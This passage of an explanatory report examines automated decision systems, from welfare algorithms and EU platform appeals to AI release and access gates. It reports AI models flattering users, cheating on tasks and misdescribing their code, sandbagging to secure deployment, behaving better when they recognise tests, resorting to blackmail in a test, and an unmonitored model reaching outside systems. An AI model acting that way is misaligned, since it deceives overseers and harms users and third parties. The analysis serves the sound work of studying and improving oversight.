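
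An agency can also accept each tribunal defeat without changing its method, as Australia did with Robodebt. One remedy would be to require the agency to publish a response within a fixed time whenever a tribunal rejects the method behind a decision. Carney concludes that Australia's reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to correct individual mistakes but neglected harm to whole groups of people.

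### When the system has to stop

Before a system goes live, an agency should choose the error level at which it will shut the system down, while it has no savings from the system to defend. The right level depends on the harm an error would cause, so it should be much lower for a system that can stop someone's income than for one that can hide an email.

Suppose an agency decides that at most 5% of its payment stops may be wrong, and it re-examines 300 of them at random each month. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the auditors will find 15 mistakes on average, though chance alone will often produce a few more or fewer. The agency could use either of two rules:

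- Stop the system if the audit gives strong evidence that the rate is above 5%, which takes about 24 mistakes.
- Let the system run only if the audit gives strong evidence that the rate is below 5%, which requires eight mistakes or fewer.

If an audit found 15 mistakes, the system would continue under the lenient rule and stop under the strict one. The strict rule makes more sense for a new or recently changed system, because nobody has good evidence that it is safe. But under this rule, a system that was wrong only 3% of the time would fail about half of these audits, so the agency would need larger samples to avoid stopping good systems. The lenient rule suits a system with a good record, and would still have about a 90% chance of stopping it in the first month after its error rate rose to 10%.

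The choice of rule would hardly have mattered for a system as bad as MiDAS. With an 85% error rate, about 17 of the first 20 randomly chosen files would have been wrong.

An agency can stop the system and still serve claimants. The software could go on approving claims while people take over the refusals, or the agency could keep existing payments running until it has fixed the fault. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the savings target should have the power to stop the system.

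### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions a week and wants a person to spend 15 minutes on each. That takes 5,000 hours, or about 143 reviewers working 35 hours a week. If it hires ten, they have 350 hours between them, or 63 seconds per case.

The table also assumes that 4,000 of the 20,000 decisions are adverse.

| Cases reviewed each week | Time per case | Reviewers |
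|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 15 minutes | 143 |
| All 20,000 | 63 seconds | 10 |
| The 4,000 adverse decisions | 15 minutes | 29 |
| The 1,000 riskiest adverse decisions and 400 chosen at random | 15 minutes | 10 |

Ten reviewers can either glance at all 20,000 decisions or examine 1,400 of them properly. The second option is usually better, but the agency must then admit that the other 18,600 decisions are fully automated and give the people affected the rights that apply to such decisions.

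These numbers are based on reviewers working 52 weeks a year and doing nothing but reviewing files. If each is available for 44 weeks, the agency needs 169 people instead of 143. At €50,000 a year each, 143 reviewers cost about €7.2 million, or roughly €7 per decision. That may be good value when each decision could stop someone's income, but it would be far too expensive for spam filtering.

Review also takes time, which matters to people waiting for a first payment. An agency can avoid much of this delay by letting software approve straightforward claims immediately and sending only possible refusals to staff.

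### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, is a large working example of an appeal system for decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, requires a platform to explain the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.

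People then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The Act doesn't require the platform to restore the post or account in the meantime.

Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though its decision isn't binding. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes. Its members' pay can't depend on who wins. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the process is usually free or cheap for users, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins.

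The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles more recent figures from the large platforms' own reports. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent appeals bodies, gives its results in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

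| Who decided | Period | Decisions | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All independent bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

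The last two rows differ because platforms often failed to send the disputed content. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, as it did in 72% of its decisions. Defaults probably also explain much of the 85.5% figure for all the independent bodies, so that figure is a poor measure of how often platforms were wrong.

A default decision doesn't help much if the platform can ignore it. The problem is clearest with account suspensions, where the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but had enough material to review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. Across all its decisions, the average time taken was 65 days.

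Compliance also varies widely. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work. TikTok's final handling of the disputed content matched the body's decisions in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. User Rights also sends the user's explanation to the platform before ruling, a step any agency could easily copy. Platforms corrected the decision at that stage in 35.8% of completed cases.

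Maynard calls the internal reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it covers only decisions that people complained about. The online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of these decisions and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube might make fewer mistakes, receive weaker complaints or be less willing to reverse its decisions. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for repeated unfounded complaints in the same six months. This may have saved reviewers' time, but the figures don't show how many of those people had a good case.

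The number of complaints raises doubts about how much human attention they get. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 45.3 million would have required about 12,500 full-time reviewers for six months, though many complaints about posts may need only a minute. The Act's wording on qualified staff doesn't make clear whether someone must read each complaint.

Few users take a dispute beyond a platform's internal complaint process. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes sent to independent bodies in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. The Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, which could reveal mistakes that nobody challenged. But it doesn't set an error rate at which a platform must switch a tool off.

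### Green's case for institutional oversight

Appeals and reviews begin after an organisation has chosen a system, but Green wants governments to focus on the choice itself. Under his proposal for "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and then get public approval before using it for high-stakes decisions.

The written justification would first have to show that using the algorithm is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became. The agency would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

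| | Little need for judgment | Great need for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

For decisions the table assigns "mainly" to people, Green would allow an algorithm to help only if rigorous research shows a benefit. An agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm would also have to test how well the two work together, first with volunteers and then with the staff who would do the job. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

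An elected body or the public would then review the agency's report. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Federal agencies could instead publish a proposal and respond to comments, as they do for new regulations.

This would make it harder for leaders to blame junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system were more responsible than the detective who used it.

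Requiring approval in advance might have stopped Robodebt, because the government would have had to defend income averaging in public. But the officials who misled the Ombudsman's office might have misled a reviewing body too. Carney notes that courts, tribunals and public hearings on new rules have each failed, in one country or another, to deal with comparable welfare systems.

Approval can also delay a system that would help people. For example, two years of hearings about the risk score in Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial would have postponed its benefits for children. Green limits the process to high-stakes uses, but those are also where a good system can help most. An agency could reduce the delay by running a small randomised trial during the review, which would also give the reviewers better evidence.

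### A better machine instead of a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that people have no general right to have a person decide their case. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part, ensure reasoned and individual treatment, or limit wider social harms, and finds none of these justifies it. He suggests instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a properly designed and tested system that also respects privacy, equality and due process.

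He argues, in part, that people often make a machine's results worse. Since 1954, studies have repeatedly found that adding human judgment to even simple statistical tools tends to increase errors. People are also inconsistent. After a 2005 Supreme Court ruling gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm, differences between judges grew sharply and almost doubled in some places.

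In an essay in Psyche, Huq gives the example of the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its exams in 2020 and estimated grades for about 175,000 students partly from data. If wealthier families appealed more often and won some increases their children didn't deserve, the appeals would add errors and make the results less equal, while the faulty formula stayed in use. He would rely on mandatory audits or an ombudsman to examine the whole system.

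Huq doesn't want machines to make every decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that he accepts that algorithms may be unable to match people on some decisions. His own article excludes ethical judgments and cases where there is nothing suitable to measure and predict.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) think the moral side of decisions about people is harder to separate from the rest. They argue that these decisions involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that relying on measurable data changes what is being decided. For example, an official assessing a late benefit form might consider that the claimant's father had just died, which a count of late forms leaves out. But Solove and Matsumi agree that people often review algorithms badly, so their argument supports having a person decide such cases from the start more than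 adding a reviewer at the end.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that a rule can work well in general and still be wrong for a particular person. It proposes judging such a rule by how much it takes the individual into account, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. An agency could use the same factors to choose cases for automatic referral. A self-employed claimant with unusual income and no savings would be a strong candidate, even if the system were accurate for most people.

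The evidence that human review adds errors comes mostly from people who overrode a prediction using their own judgment. It applies less well to a reviewer who calls an employer and learns that the software has the wrong income figure. Even a well-calibrated system will make some mistakes like this. Michigan needed an audit to discover how bad MiDAS was, but the landscaping worker it flagged for fraud still needed someone to read his file and cancel the finding.

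## What can go wrong when automated tests decide which AI models are released?

People make the final decision to release a new AI model at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so their releases are not fully automated. But much of the evidence comes from automated tests, and in some of these one AI system questions the new model while another grades its behaviour. A manager who reads only the scores has little way to spot a mistake in them, like a benefits officer who sees only a fraud flag.

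A release gate is a test or threshold that a model must pass before its developer makes it available. The gate produces a false negative when it passes a dangerous model and a false positive when it holds back a harmless one. A dangerous model can reach millions of people on its first day. If the gate holds back a harmless model, the developer loses some sales and its customers go without a useful tool.

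### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" ability, which could make an existing danger significantly worse. A model with "Critical" ability could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

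A candidate model first goes through a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model is below the threshold or has crossed it, or it can ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or testing by human experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards.

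The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members, and the chief executive can decide without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company has built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, and uses deep dives to check that the tests measure the right things. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff also apply "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't decide the outcome. They treat any one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it. Staff can seek advice from outside experts but don't have to.

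### Anthropic's automated behavioural audit

*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises Anthropic's main broad test of how a model behaves, as used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour, including honesty and safety.

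For example, the investigator might play a factory manager who asks the model to delete the record of a failed safety inspection. If the model refuses, the investigator can go back and offer a more plausible excuse. At half an hour per session, one person would need about 33 weeks to do all this by hand.

Anthropic also has evidence besides automated tests. Its system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, lists Anthropic's reviews of training data, reports from pilot users, and testing by an outside company, Andon Labs. But the automated results are prominent. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it told customers that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

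A disappointing score doesn't necessarily stop a release. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on the audit than an earlier Claude model. In another test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals ran a simulated influence campaign well enough to score in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people. These objections are reasonable, but they apply equally to a reassuring score on the same test.

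The model also comments on the evidence about itself. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar one. A model can read a long draft quickly and may notice an omission, but it is a weak check on its own honesty because a model that had deceived its testers would have good reason to approve their report.

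### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a release process is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If someone wanted to quit her job after a bad morning, the model might have encouraged her when she needed it to ask why.

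OpenAI trains its models partly by rating the responses they write and making the highly rated kind more likely. For this update, it added ratings from users, who can give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main rating that had been limiting sycophancy.

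The update went through several kinds of check before launch.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | No obstacle | They mostly concerned malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Users may like flattery |
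| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction |

The user trial was misleading because a more sycophantic model gets better results if people enjoy agreement. Some testers had been concerned about the model's tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their concerns but decided to launch it, which it later called "the wrong call".

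The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over issues such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

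OpenAI's promise to act on experts' impressions will be the hardest to keep, since experts probably also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI could keep it without blocking all of those updates by running another test whenever experts feel uneasy. For example, it could have asked the old and new versions to evaluate 100 obviously bad plans and counted how often each version approved.

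### Harms that no test covers

OpenAI's framework isn't designed to catch the kind of danger the GPT-4o update posed. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Bad advice to many individuals doesn't qualify unless the combined harm reaches that scale. Before the update, OpenAI tested for deception and invented facts, but it used the results mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

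A release test can also come too late. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during an internal hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was among those affected. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model. No release test could have prevented the harm, because the model caused it while OpenAI was still testing.

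Even tests designed to find a rare behaviour can easily miss it. If 2,300 randomly chosen conversations contained no case of some behaviour, the 3/*n* rule for random audits would put its true rate below about 0.13%. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to about 130,000 cases daily. Anthropic's investigator tries to provoke bad behaviour, so its sessions aren't a random sample of real use, and problems should be more common in them than in ordinary conversations. The audit can still miss a problem that arises only in situations nobody wrote a scenario for.

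### Retesting until a version passes

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a dangerous model by mistake. A developer tests a version, sees it fail, adjusts it and tests again. If the adjustments never fix the real problem and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In general, with an error rate of *p* and *n* attempts, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

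The last column of the table assumes that half of all projects produce only dangerous versions and the other half only safe ones, which pass 95% of the time. It also assumes that developers release the first version that passes.

| Versions tested, at most | Chance that a dangerous project gets a pass | Share of released models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
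| 20 | 64% | 39% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |

A pass after 50 attempts is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because nearly every project passes eventually. To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model at 5% over 20 attempts, the chance on each attempt could be only about 0.26%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because versions of one model resemble each other. A test that catches the first version will probably catch the next few, and some adjustments do fix the problem. Both would make the danger smaller than the table suggests. But the danger can grow if a developer trains a model on examples similar to the test, because the model may learn to behave well only in those cases. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on this risk.

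In 2025, a critic who had read the system card for Claude Opus 4 suspected that Anthropic had kept training the model until a version passed its tests, since it had run the same tests on many versions along the way. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had found so much scheming and deception in an early version that it advised against releasing that version. Apollo did not test the version that Anthropic released. The critic asked whether the system card would have looked any different if the model had been dangerous and had fooled its developer.

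An Anthropic researcher who had worked on the assessment replied that this was a poor description of the process. Most of the testing involved actively searching for ways to make the model misbehave, so there was no fixed set of tests for it to memorise. Anthropic had also left some bad behaviour largely alone. When the model resorted to blackmail in one test, the team chose not to train it on similar cases because that would have hidden the behaviour without explaining it.

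The researcher added that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. The case for release rested mainly on evidence that Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried. But he accepted that repeated searching would eventually have the same problem as repeated testing, and that these methods would not be enough for a future model that could hide its abilities or intentions.

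The reply answers the charge that Anthropic coached Opus 4 to pass. It also makes the argument for release depend on the model's limits, and such limits have changed a lot since 2025.

The critic suggested reserving some tests for the final version. If such a test also had an independent 5% error rate, the 64% risk in the example would fall to about 3%. But if the model fails, the developer will want to fix it and try again, and from then on the reserved test is part of the development process. An outside body with a large stock of secret scenarios could use a fresh set each time.

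### When the grader resembles the model

A judge model from the same family as the model it grades may share its blind spots. If both have learned from similar data that a certain kind of evasive answer is acceptable, the judge will miss the evasion for the same reason the model produced it. Michigan's staff similarly repeated MiDAS's mistake by averaging wages themselves. A judge might also favour answers written in its own style.

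Suppose a model misleads users in 100 audit sessions. A judge unrelated to the model misses 10 of them, and a related judge misses 40. An audit with the first judge would find 90 cases and an audit with the second would find 60, so a manager comparing the two might think the model had improved. People could check by grading a random sample of sessions without seeing the judge's scores. Using judges from several developers would also help, though models trained on much of the same internet text may still share some mistakes.

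Human graders don't always do better than automated ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that offered a chance to cheat. An automated grader marked some solutions as cheating. After skimming them, peralice believed the model's explanations and suspected a bug in the grader. On closer inspection, peralice found that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its own code.

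### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Such a model may behave better during the test, as a driver slows down for a speed camera, so the results may not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

There is good evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Models took more covert actions when the researchers removed passages noting that the model was being tested, and fewer when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Neither change accounted for all of the behaviour, so models were also responding to something else.

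Models can be specific when they suspect a test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named two testing organisations, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It also sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed, to preserve its chances of deployment. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who find sandbagging must either overcome it or assume that the model's real ability is higher than its score.

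In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

If a model misbehaved in 30% of the situations it believed were real and 5% of those it recognised as tests, a release gate that used tests it recognised would measure only the lower rate.

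| Share of test sessions the model recognises | Misbehaviour the test reports | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 30% |

The reported rate of bad behavior falls by three-quarters, even though the model treats its users no better. So when scores improve from one version to the next, the developer needs to know whether the model has also become better at recognizing tests.

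A model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Anthropic checks for this with tools that read a model's internal activity and a judge model that scores how much awareness of a test shaped the model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer using the name cheema reports that such awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the audit sessions for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

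As cheema objects, Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might act recklessly because it thinks the consequences aren't real. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. That would solve the problem if the model complied, but it can recognise the tests that would be used to check whether it does.

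More realistic tests should help. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which OpenAI simulates deployment using its employees' work with Codex, its coding tool. These tasks are harder to distinguish from real use because they are real use until the simulation begins.

### Where to draw the line

Even a perfectly accurate score needs a threshold, and critics complain that some thresholds are vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews each of Anthropic's system cards in detail, calls the company's decisions about risk levels "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and then forms an impression, though he thinks most of these decisions turn out well.

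One of Mowshowitz's examples is a biology exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model, but no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stayed below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but he complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have crossed it.

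Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about whether a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been reached. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic says it has not, and gives as one reason that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Mowshowitz cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that AI had sped up development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three. Given that estimate, a system would pass under a lenient stopping rule but fail under a strict one, which requires strong evidence that the system is below the limit.

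### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A release gate slowed OpenAI down in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that automated results and expert opinion could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. A model with this ability could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

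On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models during development, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company said it needed to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework and would revise it.

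The framework originally required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did this quickly. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities.

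The episode is evidence that the tests can produce a result the company doesn't want and that managers will sometimes act on it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Outsiders can't easily judge whether four weeks was enough, because OpenAI set the standard, did the work and decided that it had finished.

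Competition makes it harder for developers to delay a release. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. Still, OpenAI held back again in late September, when it pulled the release of GPT-6.1 after security worries, as Hale reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

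### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Waiting would put a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to wait at the same point. Developers could agree on a measure of model ability and require stronger safeguards at each new level. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

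(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two words, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable.

Perplexity has some advantages as a release gate. It is a single number that requires no AI judge, and an outsider with access to the model could calculate it on secret text. It also doesn't depend on how the model acts in a staged scenario, so evaluation awareness may matter less.

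But perplexity can miss abilities that have little to do with predicting text. A limit on perplexity might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This training can make a model much better at hacking but no better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article.

A developer could also game the measure by making the model's probabilities less confident. If the model gave its most likely word a probability of 40% instead of 80%, its perplexity would rise and it would look weaker, but it could still pick the same word. Inspectors could probably detect this trick, but a shift towards reinforcement learning would be harder to deal with because it involves no cheating. Perplexity also measures a model's ability, not its conduct. Developers could use it to decide when to take more care, but the GPT-4o update would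 have passed a perplexity test.

### Outside testers and auditors

Outsiders already have some influence on releases. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for weeks after the US government raised concerns about hacking. The Astra system card reports tests by Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute. But *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR's outside evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol could act on its own was inconclusive.

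Independent auditors could examine a developer's release process as a whole, but an annual audit couldn't cover every release in time. Anthropic published system cards for at least three new models between September and November 2026, and OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in the same period. Auditors would also mostly have to check whether a company followed its own procedures, so a company with weak procedures could still pass. The VA's automated survivor benefits passed their quality checks in this way.

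Auditors could learn more by testing the gates directly. They could re-grade a random sample of audit sessions by hand, count how many versions failed before one passed, and check that outside testers had seen the final version. They could also give the company's testers a model with a planted fault to see whether they find it, just as an agency can test its reviewers with invented files. It matters who appoints and pays the auditors, because an auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee may hesitate to report a failure.

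### Release gates and the five failure conditions

Release gates do better than MiDAS or Robodebt on some of the five failure conditions and worse on others.

| Failure condition | Release gates at OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Nobody measures errors | Partly present. The companies test their models heavily, but no public figure shows how often the gates are wrong |
| Reviewers lack time, information or authority | Partly present. OpenAI's advisers can only recommend, and models that recognise tests limit what anyone can learn |
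| Affected people are not told or cannot answer | Present. People harmed by a release have no part in the decision and no appeal |
| Corrected cases do not change the rule | Mostly absent. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests after GPT-4o and a revised framework after the events of 2026 |
| The operator gains from errors or does not bear their cost | Largely present. An early release brings in revenue, and much of the harm would fall on others |

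The error rate of the gates will stay uncertain for a long time because there are few releases to measure it on. Even if a gate had stopped all 20 dangerous models it tested, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. In practice, nobody knows how many of the models that passed were dangerous, though a disaster could reveal that one was.

The biggest difference from the other systems is that people harmed by a model's release can't appeal the decision. A claimant whose benefit stops can dispute it, though few do. If a criminal uses a newly released model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients had no part in the decision to release it and may not learn that a model was involved. They might sue someone afterwards, but they can't ask OpenAI or Anthropic to reconsider the decision just for them, because a release applies to everyone.

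When a flawed model passes its tests and is released, the closest thing to a remedy is withdrawing it. OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o within days because the model ran on the company's own computers, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take back the copies.

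## What can go wrong when automated systems decide who may use an AI model?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI receive far too many requests for employees to judge each one, so they rely on access gates, which are automated checks that decide whether a person or request may use a model or some of its abilities. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system, reads each request or answer and blocks those it rates as dangerous. An account ban shuts someone out completely. An identity or profession check unlocks extra abilities for people who can show, for example, that they protect computer systems for a living.

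Many blocked requests do little harm. A student who asks how cells divide may lose nothing if a slightly weaker model answers. But a programmer who loses her account the day before a deadline is in much the same position as a customer whose bank account is frozen overnight.

### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Write *F* for the cost of a false positive (blocking a harmless request) and *M* for the cost of a false negative (missing a harmful one). Allowing the request costs *pM* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

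*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If allowing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block only requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the company should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance (about 0.1%) of being harmful.

| Invented example | Requests | Harmful | Chance of harm | Decision at a 0.1% threshold |
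|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday programming | 909,000 | 9 | 0.001% | Allow |
| Ambiguous security work | 90,000 | 180 | 0.2% | Block |
| Apparent attacks | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | Block |

This gate blocks 91,000 requests, and 99.3% of them are harmless. The base-rate effect makes some false positives unavoidable, but the company chooses to accept others. Allowing the ambiguous group would let through 89,820 harmless requests and 180 harmful ones, and those 180 would do as much harm as 180,000 false positives.

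*M* should include only the harm that a block prevents. If a criminal can get the same answer from another company's model, blocking him prevents little harm. A fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model, reduces *F* because the user still gets an answer.

The formula is weak because nobody knows what numbers to put into it. A company that sets *M* at a million times *F* can justify blocking anything with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The company may also underestimate *F*, since most of that burden falls on users. Even *p* is hard to check, because the company would have to find out what thousands of people intended to do with the answers.

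### Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to a small number of trusted organisations. If a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 usually answered instead.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

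In cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

- It tries to block everything that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware.
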